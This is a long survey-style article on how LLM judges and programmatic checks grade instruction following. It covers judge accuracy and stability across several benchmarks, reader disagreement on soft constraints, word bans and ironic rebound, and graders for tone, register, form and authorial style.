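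The grading procedure can change a benchmark's results. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same CFBench responses, all from one small model. When the judges graded a whole checklist at once without giving reasons, the model's constraint satisfaction rate was 55 percent according to GPT-5.1 and 80 percent according to GPT-4o. When the judges graded one check at a time and gave reasons, the three rates ranged from 62 to 74 percent.

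### Partial fulfilment and small changes

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lets judges answer "partial" as well as "yes" or "no". Human annotators used the same three labels to grade responses from a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 653 constraints from 141 instructions. They labelled 555 constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88.

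Always answering yes would have been right 85.0 percent of the time. Only three of the eleven judge set-ups did better, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8 percent. GPT-5.2 was right 80.9 percent of the time with reasoning and 77.5 percent without it. But accuracy is a poor measure of what the judges add, because yes is so common. Lee and colleagues also averaged the F1 scores for yes, partial and no, which gives the three labels equal weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning came first on that measure with 0.64, compared with 0.31 for always answering yes.

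The judges did worst on partial fulfilment. Most of them labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial", which would inflate a model's score if partial fulfilment counted as failure. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), however, judges that graded research plans were stricter than the experts, probably because they interpreted partial fulfilment differently.

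Lee and colleagues also made changes that should not affect the verdicts. They paraphrased or rearranged sentences in the responses, in one case changing a "still" pond to a "tranquil" one. Annotators kept only the 201 of 282 versions for which every label still held. Separately, they changed the judge's prompt by reordering the constraints, reformatting the list, or moving sections around. Depending on the judge, the changed responses altered 3.6 to 7.5 percent of verdicts and the changed prompts altered 2.9 to 10.5 percent.

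The changes corrected wrong verdicts about as often as they made right ones wrong, so a benchmark average may move less than the individual verdicts do. The instability matters more to someone who wants to know whether one particular letter sounds reassuring, or who trains a model on the individual verdicts.

Reasoning improved the averaged F1 score of every judge that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, but it didn't always make the verdicts more stable. They ran each judge five times with some randomness in its output. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave differing verdicts on 2.9 percent of constraints without reasoning and on 14.1 percent with it.

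### Ranking several responses

Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts often need to know which of several responses is best. *IF-RewardBench* tests judges on this using 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, with up to eight responses per instruction, all from the same model. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. For example, if an instruction asks for a cheerful explanation of the moon within a word limit, a cheerful response within the limit beats a gloomy one of the same length. A cheerful response that is too long and a gloomy one within the limit are not ranked against each other, because that would require deciding which constraint matters more.

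The judge answers the checklist for each response and ranks the responses by the share of constraints met. Kendall's tau measures how well this ranking matches the human one. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order, 0 if there is no relation and -1 if every pair is reversed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609, GPT-5.1 0.525 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.395. People who had not helped build the benchmark scored 0.755.

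All the judges were better at recognizing satisfied constraints than violated ones. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.909 for satisfied constraints and 0.681 for violated ones, while Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, had 0.840 and 0.251. A judge that misses violations gives many responses the same high score, which makes them hard to rank. Stronger models' responses were also harder to judge. This is a reason for caution about CFBench's expert check, which used only a weak model's responses.

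The human score of 0.755 covers only the 71.2 percent of pairs that remained after annotators reviewed every pair and removed ambiguous ones. The removed pairs included some in which both responses broke a constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly. Both people and judges would probably have scored lower on the removed pairs.

### Deliberate violations and near-misses

The judges in *SEQUOR* look much better. To choose a judge for its long conversations, *SEQUOR* paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote two answers to every pair, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. The four candidate judges were right in 91.5 to 94.9 percent of cases. They caught at least 98.1 percent of the violations but accepted only 84.9 to 91.1 percent of the answers meant to comply.

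In IF-RewardBench, judges had the most trouble recognizing violations. A violation is probably harder to recognize when the model was trying to follow the constraint than when it was told to break it. A model told to violate "sound cheerful" can write a lament about the cold, dark moon, which is clearly not cheerful. A model that tries to sound cheerful and falls short is more likely to write "What a great question!" followed by three flat sentences, and the judge has to decide whether the opening is enough. Near-misses like this are the kind of case that comes up in practice.

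SEQUOR and RubricEval both tested two of the same judges. SEQUOR's test has equal numbers of compliant and violating answers, so a judge's accuracy on it equals its balanced accuracy.

| Judge | SEQUOR | RubricEval, easy | RubricEval, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.6 | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.5 | 89.9 | 63.9 |

The tests use different constraints, so the way the violations arose does not explain all of the drop. Before its test, SEQUOR kept only constraints on which three judges gave the same verdict in at least 70 percent of trials, which removed constraints such as "Write a creative response." Those three judges were among the four it then tested, so they were tested on constraints on which they were known to agree.

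The lower score on compliant answers may partly reflect incorrect labels. A model that tries to meet a constraint can fail, and people inspected only some of the answers, so some answers labeled compliant may not be. A judge that correctly rejected one of these would be marked wrong.

Deliberate violations can be subtle. For part of their human-labelled set, Pan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to make a compliant response break one constraint while changing as little as possible, and annotators confirmed that each edit had worked. The original and edited responses are therefore similar, and it is known which one breaks the constraint, but these violations may differ from those that models produce on their own.

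### Same verdict, different reasons

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) studied consistency separately from accuracy, using two workplace applications that write performance reviews and career statements. Four models wrote 320 texts from invented employee profiles, and each model then judged every text 90 times, giving 115,200 judgements. Some checks were objective, such as a 200-word limit, and others were subjective, such as a motivational tone.

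The judges' verdicts agreed across repeated runs an average of 99.3 to 99.9 percent of the time on objective checks and more than 99.9 percent on subjective ones. Shergadwala had set the judges to choose the most probable next word at each step, so high agreement is unsurprising. It is also weak evidence that the judges can tell a motivational text from a dull one, because a judge that passed every text would be perfectly consistent.

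The reasons varied far more. Shergadwala grouped the reasons a judge gave for the same check on the same text and measured the share in the largest group. For the 200-word limit, the share was 19 percent, because the judges kept reporting different word counts. It was over 90 percent for several checks a judge could support with a quotation, such as whether a text mentioned two listed skills. Among subjective checks, it ranged from 35 percent for an "action-oriented" statement to 83 percent for a "punchy" slogan.

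If a judge's reasons vary between runs, that is a bad sign for a word count, since a text can't have both 185 and 192 words. It may be harmless for tone, because a motivational paragraph can contain several motivating phrases, and a judge that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in another may be right both times. The figures for subjective constraints are therefore weaker grounds for distrust than those for word counts, which a program should check anyway.

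A verdict can be wrong even when the judge gives a convincing reason for it. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges often gave reasons that fitted their own verdicts when people preferred the other response. Ten of the twelve judges also favoured longer responses more often than people did.

### Newer judges on clearer checks

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results. They tested newer judges on 2,458 checks of research reports and coding sessions. Two groups of people independently labelled every check, agreed on 90.4 percent of them (kappa 0.81), and resolved the rest by going back to the evidence.

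On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7 percent. Human labels averaged 94.5 percent before disagreements were resolved. On coding sessions, which are much longer, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4 percent and people reached 90.5. The comparison probably favours people, because the final labels were based on their original ones. The makers of these judges have since released stronger models, so the best current judges may do better.

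Peng and colleagues had first removed checks that called for subjective preference, combined several conditions or lacked the evidence to decide them. About 6 percent of the original checks were ambiguous or unverifiable for these reasons. The results suggest that strong judges can match people when a check is clear and the evidence is in the text, but they don't show how well the same judges would grade a subjective instruction such as "sound cheerful".

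### If readers disagree, what is there to get right?

One response to all these tests is that they ask the wrong question. If people disagree about whether a response is cheerful, there may be nothing for a judge to get right. The argument rests on four premises:

1. A verdict can be right or wrong only if something settles whether the response meets the constraint.
2. For a soft constraint, only the judgement of competent readers can settle it.
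3. Competent readers often disagree about soft constraints.
4. Where competent readers disagree, their judgement settles nothing.

If all four hold, a judge's verdicts on many soft constraints are neither right nor wrong, and its accuracy on them measures only agreement with whoever wrote the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, agrees with much of this. It describes tasks that have no single correct rating and argues that merging experts' ratings into one "gold" label erases legitimate views. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) adds that a judge has to pick one reading of a contested criterion, so its result leaves out the others.

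When readers disagree about whether a response meets a soft constraint, the person who made the request can settle the matter. A museum curator who asked for a cheerful card, for example, can say whether she meant playful or merely friendly. Benchmarks mostly lose this information because annotators see the request but can't ask the person who wrote it what they meant.

How often readers disagree depends on what they judge. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), people's agreement was 0.78 when they compared texts for content, 0.64 for style and 0.40 for usefulness. People who labelled stories for *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also agreed less about genre, tone and style than about qualities such as completeness, though their overall agreement was 91.6 percent. But in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings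 had an average correlation of 0.97, so human disagreement can't explain much of the gap between those ratings and the judges'.

A low kappa can exaggerate disagreement. For *Handle with CARE* (2026), three experts judged whether a model had described the tone of online comments acceptably. Each pair of experts agreed about 95 percent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.38. The experts accepted nearly every description, and kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each accept 95 percent of items would agree on 90.5 percent of them by chance, so actual agreement of 95 percent gives a kappa of only 0.47.

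Discussion can resolve some disagreements between people, such as those that arise because someone missed a sentence or because they set different cutoffs for partial success. The weakest premise is therefore that disagreement can't be resolved. In IF-RewardBench, annotators who checked the first round of verdicts agreed with the final labels at a kappa of 0.87, compared with 0.67 between the two original annotators. The higher figure probably reflects both some deference to verdicts the checkers had already seen and some correction of mistakes.

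Judges sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, as we would expect if there were nothing to get right. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by chatbots, the kappa between judge and annotators was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between annotators. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared the same five judges with the same three people on the same items, and the results differed by criterion. Agreement between judges and people reached 88 percent of the level among the people themselves for task quality, but only 58 and 66 percent for two subjective criteria. There was therefore something to get right in the subjective ratings, because the people shared something that the judges missed.

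The argument does hold for a smaller group of cases, where careful readers understand the constraint the same way and still disagree. Researchers have three main options for these cases, each with a drawback.

Researchers can remove a source of disagreement by writing clearer checks, for example by specifying whether the tone must be cheerful throughout or only overall. But if they check for exclamation marks instead of cheerfulness, readers will agree perfectly on the result, and the check will no longer test what the user asked for.

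They can also use more raters. Suppose 70 percent of all suitable readers would call a response cheerful. Two readers chosen at random will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The majority of three readers will say yes 78 percent of the time, and the majority of nine 90 percent. More raters make the label a better guide to what most readers think, but a 2-1 vote still produces the same "yes" as a unanimous one.

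With the same numbers, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. A judge that always sides with the majority of all readers will match a random reader 70 percent of the time and the verdict of a three-person panel 78 percent of the time, while two readers will match only 58 percent of the time. This is probably why the judge in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* agreed with the combined human labels on genre, tone and style slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another. That result doesn't mean the judge is better than a person at judging tone.

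The third option is to report how readers divide. The reference would be "seven of ten readers found it cheerful" instead of "cheerful: yes", and the judge would have to predict that share. This prediction can be right or wrong even when a single verdict can't be, so the argument from disagreement no longer applies. Running a judge ten times can't replace asking ten readers, since Shergadwala's judges gave almost identical answers each time on questions such as whether a text shows empathy. This option also needs more labels, because three annotators can only split 3-0 or 2-1, and telling a 60 percent majority from an 80 percent one takes dozens of readers for each response.

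## Lexical constraints: which words to use and avoid

A lexical constraint requires or forbids particular words or a certain kind of word. Readers will rarely disagree about whether a text contains the word "beautiful", though they may disagree about whether it is cheerful. Some papers define the type more narrowly. Zhang and colleagues' CFBench counts only required words and symbols as lexical, and puts prohibitions in a separate "inverse" category. Ren and colleagues' *SEIF* includes rules about letters and word forms. Neither definition has an obvious place for "avoid jargon", which is also a rule about word choice.

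### From literal to judged

| Constraint | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|
| Include "beautiful" | Whether the word occurs |
| Never use "beautiful" | Whether it occurs, and whether "beautifully" counts |
| Use "light" as a verb | What the word does in its sentence |
| Use "light" to mean "not heavy" | Which sense the word has |
| Avoid jargon | Which words the reader won't know |
| Use plain words | Whether a simpler word would have done |
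| Avoid clichés | Whether a phrase is worn out in this context |

*ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, has keyword constraints that cover the first four rows. They govern a keyword's inclusion, exclusion, frequency, order, position, part of speech and dictionary sense. The last row is the hardest to check with a string search, because whether a phrase is a cliché depends on context. "At the end of the day" is a cliché in a business memo but literal when a lighthouse keeper lights his lamp at the end of the day.

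Programs are very good at checking literal rules about wording. In *LexInstructEval*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) write each rule as a location, a comparison and a value, such as "the last sentence", "does not contain" and "beautiful". Their program agreed with human experts on 97 percent of 500 cases. Reviewers had already removed ambiguous rules, so the result covers only explicit string rules, not word choice in general.

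### Where string matching fails

A search for "beautiful" misses "beauty". Comparing stems, the parts that related words share, can fix this, but it can also forbid too much. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had models play Taboo in Italian. A player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card, or words with the same root. One card forbids the exclamation *per la miseria*, which contains *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"). The paper's bluntest method blocked every vocabulary item that shared a beginning with a forbidden stem. For this card, it blocked 2,171 items, including *larghezza* ("width").

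The choice between checking exact words and checking stems affects people's scores too. When people described words spontaneously, 97.4 percent of their descriptions passed the exact-word check, but only 82.1 percent passed the check that also covered related forms. Some of that gap may come from false alarms by the stemming program.

Quotation causes a different problem. Suppose a company tells a chatbot never to use the word "cheap", and a customer asks what "cheap" means in a review. An answer that quotes the word breaks the rule as written, but probably isn't what the company wanted to prevent. A checking program could ignore anything in quotation marks, but then "our 'cheap' flights" would pass.

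A response can also include a required word that serves no purpose in the text. "The moon has phases. Beautiful." contains "beautiful", but a user who asked for the word presumably wanted it in a sentence that would be incomplete without it.

Synonyms are harder to classify, because whether "inexpensive" breaks a ban on "cheap" depends on the reason for the ban. In the game Taboo, finding a synonym is good play. But if a company bans "cheap" because it wants customers to stop thinking about price, "inexpensive" is just as bad, and the company should have set a semantic constraint, which concerns what the text says. A constraint on register, meaning how formal the text sounds, is different from both lexical and semantic constraints.

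| Rewritten sentence | Avoids the word "close" | Leaves out the weather | Sounds formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum will shut early on Friday because of the storm. | Yes | No | No |
| The museum will close early on Friday. | No | Yes | No |
| We regret to inform visitors that, owing to the storm, the museum will close early on Friday. | No | No | Yes |

Word choice contributes to register, as "owing to" does here, but no single word has to appear for a sentence to sound formal.

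### Why did a simple type rank low?

Zhang and colleagues compared eight leading models of 2024. The models did worse on lexical constraints, word counts and sentence counts than on writing for a given audience (such as a six-year-old) or producing a set number of items (such as three articles).

The grading probably explains part of it. A missing word is a clear failure, while a judge can pass a poem that suits a six-year-old only fairly well. CFBench's lexical type also covers the exact placement of words, which is harder than including them. The judge may also have made mistakes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), GPT-4 was asked to pick the better of two responses. When the answer depended on a lexical constraint, it was right 40 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 50 percent for guessing. CFBench used the later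 GPT-4o, but if that model made similar errors, they would have lowered the score of any constraint that models mostly met.

Vasileva (2026) ran a newer test in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, giving 15 models one to twelve constraints at a time and checking each constraint with a program instead of a judge.

| Constraint | Met when alone (%) | Met on average, with 1 to 12 constraints (%) |
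|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Include given words | 98 | 80 |
| Write a set number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Write an acrostic | 99 | 50 |
| Avoid a given letter | 47 | 51 |

CFBench's ranking only partly holds. Sentence counts are still fragile, but only when combined with other constraints. Simple requirements to include or avoid certain words are now among the most robust constraints in the test. As more constraints were added, performance on lexical constraints fell about half as fast as performance on structural ones. But the lexical group is mixed, since it also includes acrostics, where the first letters have to spell something, and the ban on a letter, which models broke about half the time even when it was the only constraint.

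Vasileva attributes the pattern to how long a model has to keep track of a constraint. A model meets a required-word constraint as soon as it writes the word, but it can get a sentence count wrong until the last full stop. To measure this, she compared the pass rate with a score that gives partial credit. The gap was 2 percentage points for required words, 20 for sentence counts and 49 for the banned letter, and compliance tended to deteriorate faster for constraints with larger gaps. The test has no audience constraints, so it can't show whether those are still easier for models than lexical ones.

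Some models still fail to include required words. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked six models, several of them small, for short answers that used a given keyword exactly once. They chose keywords that did not appear in the task. The models complied 77.4 percent of the time, and when they failed, they usually left the word out. An unrelated word is probably harder to fit into a one-line answer than into an essay.

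### Telling a model not to use a word

A ban is easy to obey if the answer doesn't need the word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how much this matters, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". He first measured the probability P₀ that the model would give the obvious answer with no ban in place. Then he added "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer" and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The model used the banned word in 5 percent of samples when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when it was 0.8 or more. The fitted curve is

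P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀))

which rises from 5 percent at P₀ = 0 to 45 percent at P₀ = 1. It describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

The 44 percent figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary writing. The prompt also required an answer of exactly one English word, and no single word except "Paris" correctly names the capital of France. A model could therefore obey the ban on "Paris" only by giving a wrong or evasive answer.

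Taboo is a fairer test, because a player can always find another way to describe something. Banning the forbidden words in the prompt raised the share of descriptions that avoided them from 34.0 to 91.2 percent for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. gpt-oss-20b complied with the ban 72.2 percent of the time without reasoning and 97.4 percent with it, and the remaining violations with reasoning were all related forms of the forbidden words, not the words themselves.

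Reasoning doesn't reliably help models follow word rules, though. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that it had no stable effect on compliance with rules about forbidden words, required words or keyword counts across five sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning may matter more in Taboo because the forbidden words are the ones a description would normally use.

Obeying the ban did not make the descriptions useful. In Candussio and colleagues' study, people guessed the target from 23 percent of the descriptions that models wrote with the ban in the prompt. That rose to 38 percent when the software blocked forbidden words as the model wrote. People guessed the target from 85 percent of the descriptions that other people had written with time to think, though those were for different cards.

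#### Does naming the word backfire?

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in nine open models. They wrote "do not mention X", followed it with up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text, and measured the probability that X would come next. X was often more probable soon after the ban, especially when the added text was on a related topic. The largest OpenAI model they tested, gpt-oss-20b, showed little or no rebound.

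This is weak evidence that the ban itself backfires. Mann and colleagues measured the rise against the probability of X after the longest added text, and a recently mentioned word may be more probable than one mentioned much earlier, with or without a "do not". Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, were also not trained to follow instructions.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares how easily a concept can be recovered from a model's internal states when the prompt mentions it, forbids it or leaves it out. A forbidden concept was much easier to recover than an absent one, but harder than one the prompt simply mentioned. So naming a word makes its concept more prominent in the model's internal states, and forbidding the word only partly reverses this.

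The failures in Rana's tests fit this account. In 27 percent of them, the ban made the word more probable, compared with 13 percent of the successes. In another 40 percent, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. In the remaining third, it made little difference. Rana also tested the idea that the model fails when it attends more to the banned word than to the words "Do not". This was true of 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes, so the result doesn't support the idea.

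Models can also apply a prohibition too broadly. Zhan and colleagues reworded their rule about using a keyword exactly once without changing what it required. Compliance fell from 77.4 percent with the positive wording to 55.3 percent with a "do not" version and 44.3 percent with an "avoid" version. In a slightly larger group of seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8 to 58.9 percent under "avoid". The models seem to have treated a rule about how often to use the word as a rule against using it.

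Negative wording does not always hurt compliance. For JSON output, the "avoid" wording did best. For another rule, an exact word count, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence cut compliance from 54.9 to 36.7 percent, almost as much as an "avoid" version did.

Rana suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with something like "Do not mention any cities", but did not test the change. It might reduce priming, but it would also turn a lexical constraint into a semantic one, which a string search cannot check.

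### How graders handle "avoid jargon"

The simplest approach is a list of forbidden terms. For an explanation of the moon's phases, the list might include "gibbous" and "syzygy". The list will omit any term its writer didn't think of, and checking for matches doesn't account for how a word is used. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* has a similar constraint, also graded by a program, that asks for positive language and tells models to avoid terms such as "problem" and "risk". A plain list of those terms would penalize "no problem" and "risk-free" but pass "you will lose your savings".

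A frequency measure flags words that are rare in a large collection of text, so no one has to list jargon by hand. But rarity doesn't reliably identify jargon. "Marmalade" is uncommon but plain, while "terminator" is familiar from the films but in astronomy means the line between the light and dark parts of the moon. Readability formulas, such as the Flesch scale, which the same benchmark uses to set a target, are cruder still because they ignore how familiar a word is.

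A judge can recognize the astronomical sense of "terminator" from context, but it still has to decide whether "the line between light and dark, which astronomers call the terminator" breaks the rule. It does if the rule bans all technical terms, but not if the rule only requires that readers understand every word. A more careful prompt could have the judge list each technical term and mark whether the text explains it, so that a person could at least check the verdict. The prompt would also have to specify who the readers are, because "orbit" is jargon to some readers but not to others.

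## Stylistic constraints: tone, register, form and authorial style

Stylistic constraints concern the manner of a whole text more than its individual words. For example, an explanation of the moon's phases can avoid every technical term and still sound cold, stuffy, or unlike the person who will sign it. People often confuse the four kinds of stylistic constraint: tone, register, form and authorial style.

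Tone is the attitude a text expresses towards its subject or reader, such as anger or warmth. Register is the kind of language that suits an occasion, and registers differ mostly in how formal they are. Form, or genre, is the set of conventions for a kind of document, such as the greeting and signature of a letter or the definition that opens an encyclopedia entry. Authorial style is the set of habits by which readers recognize a particular writer, whether a famous author such as Shakespeare or a colleague who never uses capital letters in emails.

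Take the notice "The lift is out of order until Monday. Please use the stairs."

| What changes | Rewritten notice |
|---|---|
| Tone: apologetic | We are very sorry that the lift is out of order until Monday. Please use the stairs. |
| Register: casual | Lift's bust till Monday, so take the stairs. |
| Form: diary entry | Friday. Lift out of order until Monday. Took the stairs. |
| Authorial style: Hemingway | The lift was broken. It would be broken until Monday. There were the stairs, and the stairs were good. |

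It is hard to change tone, register, form or style alone. The casual notice also sounds friendlier than the original, and the Hemingway version has become a story. A change in register can also signal a change in tone. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), a study of Nigerian public discourse, switching from Standard English to Pidgin can itself mark a remark as sarcastic. Graders still need to distinguish these constraints, because a user who asks for an apologetic notice hasn't asked for a casual one. Writing in Shakespeare's style also differs from answering as Shakespeare, which is a role constraint.

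### Hard cases

"Thank you for your usual prompt service" is sincere if the parcel came the next day and sarcastic if it took three weeks. Suppose a user asks for a sarcastic complaint, and the model writes one so polite that the company takes it as praise. A judge that has read the request will probably find the sarcasm because it knows to look for it, but the company hasn't seen the request. A better test would give the complaint and the facts to someone who hasn't seen the instruction. Even then, readers may disagree. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of sarcasm in Yoruba, reports an average kappa of 0.77 between pairs of annotators, and quotes 0.56 to 0.62 from an earlier study of English tweets.

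As a parody, the Hemingway notice uses his best-known habits (short sentences, repetition, the word "good") more densely than he usually did. A grader that counts those habits could rate it above a real page of Hemingway. Readers would recognize whom it imitates but wouldn't mistake it for his work. That is enough for a user who wants a joke, but not for one who wants a convincing imitation, and "in the style of Hemingway" could be a request for either.

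Some users ask for a text that is both formal and warm. People often show warmth by being casual, but a formal text can be warm too. For example, a condolence letter might say, "I was deeply sorry to learn of your father's death; he was unfailingly kind to me." Register and tone need separate checks, because a grader that treats emotional language as a sign of informality will wrongly fail this letter.

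Models asked to write like Shakespeare can fall back on archaic words such as "thou" and "hath". "Thou shalt observe that the moon hath phases" uses these words but otherwise reads like a modern textbook, with none of Shakespeare's imagery or rhythm. A check for archaic vocabulary would accept that sentence but reject "The course of true love never did run smooth", a real line from *A Midsummer Night's Dream* that contains no archaic words.

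### Judges and classifiers

A judge that answers a yes/no question, such as "Is the tone apologetic?", is the most flexible grader of style because it needs no training for a new style. But the question doesn't specify how many slips a text may contain. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) addresses this with a graded scale based on the response's dominant register. A response with one sentence out of register still counts as a full match. A response that starts in the requested style and then reverts to the model's usual one is a partial match, and a response in the usual style throughout is no match.

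*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.858 between a judge's style scores and people's. That figure compares averages for five models in four styles, so it shows that the judge ranks systems much as people do, but not how often it is right about an individual letter.

A trained classifier is narrower. Researchers train it on sentences that people have labelled formal or informal, or angry or calm. The classifier then gives a new text a probability, say 0.93 for "formal". *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) compared such measures with human ratings of texts that models had rewritten in a new style. The share of texts that a classifier assigned to the target style tracked the ratings moderately to well. Measures based on the classifier's confidence generally did better, which makes sense if people rate style by degree.

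Classifiers learn whatever separates their training examples, which may be only a symptom of the style. A deliberately simple program makes the weakness easy to see. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, needed an automatic check for formal against casual tone. Their program counts the full forms in a response, such as "do not", and the contractions, such as "don't":

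formality = full forms / (full forms + contractions)

If the check finds three or fewer such forms, it looks at greetings and vocabulary instead. A long letter full of slang would score as perfectly formal if it avoided contractions. The constraint specifies a "tone", but the check measures register, so it doesn't measure whether a formal letter is warm. The tense check had a similar flaw. It treated any response without past-tense verbs as present tense, so a response in the future tense passed.

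A formality grader can also work better in one language than another. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to rate formality from 0 to 1. On 30 texts per language, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Two people's ratings of the same texts correlated at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew, so the model was slightly below human agreement in English and well below it in Hebrew. With so few texts, these figures are rough.

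*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* points out that when a grader looks only at style, a system can raise its score by returning random sentences in the target style, whatever the user asked for. Researchers therefore usually grade content and fluency as well.

### Authorship vectors

Nobody can list all the habits that make up one person's style, so researchers train models to find them. An authorship model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and places texts by the same author close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

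similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a common form of training, the model sees three texts at a time: an anchor text a, another text p by the same author, and a text n by someone else. It pays a penalty unless p is closer to the anchor than n is, by some margin m:

penalty = max(0, m − similarity(a, p) + similarity(a, n))

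Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty over many such triples.

Each author tends to return to the same topics. If one always writes about football and another about tax, a model can tell them apart by topic without learning anything about style. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) calls this the content-confound problem. One remedy, described in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), is to use texts by different authors from the same online conversation. The texts are probably about the same topic, so the model has to find some other difference. Another remedy is to train on near-identical paraphrases that differ only in known features of style. These remedies may not be enough. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats it as an open question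 whether style and content can be separated at all, and cites a study in which many supposedly topic-neutral features varied with topic.

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) measures how well a classifier can identify an author from subject matter without the author's style. The classifier named the right author for 53.2 percent of real scientific abstracts. When a model wrote new abstracts from the same outlines in a neutral style, the classifier still named the right author for 31.0 percent. The paper therefore uses 31.0 percent as the floor and 53.2 percent as the ceiling for its results, so a system that scores 35 percent at imitating authors has barely improved on neutral writing about the right subject.

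*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* compares graders directly. Each grader is given a reference text and picks which of two candidates is closer to it in style. The 636 sets of texts cover eight kinds of writing, from song lyrics to scientific abstracts. In the easiest version, one candidate is by the same author and the other is by someone else in a different kind of writing. In the next, both candidates are the same kind of writing. In the hardest, a model wrote both for the same request, but was given a sample of the author's work for only one of them.

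| Grader | Different kinds of writing | Same kind, different authors | Model-written, with or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |
| StyleDistance (vectors) | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 86.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The hardest version of the test is closest to how people use these graders, and on it the judge's lead over BLEU, which counts shared phrases, is within the margin of error. The style vectors' scores fall the most, probably because they relied on differences in genre and topic that this version removes. Some of the errors may come from the writing model rather than the graders, because the test counts the text written with a sample of the author's work as correct, and the sample may not have made that text any closer to the author's style.

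Combining graders helps when they are weak in different ways. In the same study, a mix of word-overlap measures and style vectors did better than any of them alone, but adding other graders to GPT-4.1 did not reliably improve results. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) averages six authorship classifiers to reduce the bias of any single one. Four of the six use the paper's own technique, so they may well share mistakes that averaging can't remove.

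### Imitating everyday authors

Famous writers are easy to imitate in one respect, because models are trained on their books and on a great deal written about them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate 400 ordinary people who had written emails, blogs, forum posts or news articles. For each of about 40,000 texts, a model received five other texts by the same person and a summary of what to write. Four of the six models also wrote from the summary alone, as a baseline.

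Wang and colleagues graded the results in four ways. An attribution model picks the likeliest authors from a list. A verification model decides whether two texts have the same author. A third grader measures how far a text lies from the author's usual habits, using explicit features such as word types and sentence structure. If x is the list of features for the new text, μ the author's average and Σ the way the features vary together, the distance is

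d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to a departure where the author is consistent. An exclamation mark adds more to the distance if the author never uses them than if the author uses them now and then. The last grader, GPTZero, is a commercial detector of AI-written text.

The table gives the share of texts for which the correct person was among the attribution model's top five guesses. The two right-hand columns show results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

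| Kind of writing | Real texts | Five samples and a summary | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9 | 92.2 | 87.7 |
| Emails | 79.8 | 59.6 | 28.9 |
| Blogs | 95.5 | 44.3 | 19.6 |
| Forum posts | 89.7 | 35.6 | 19.1 |

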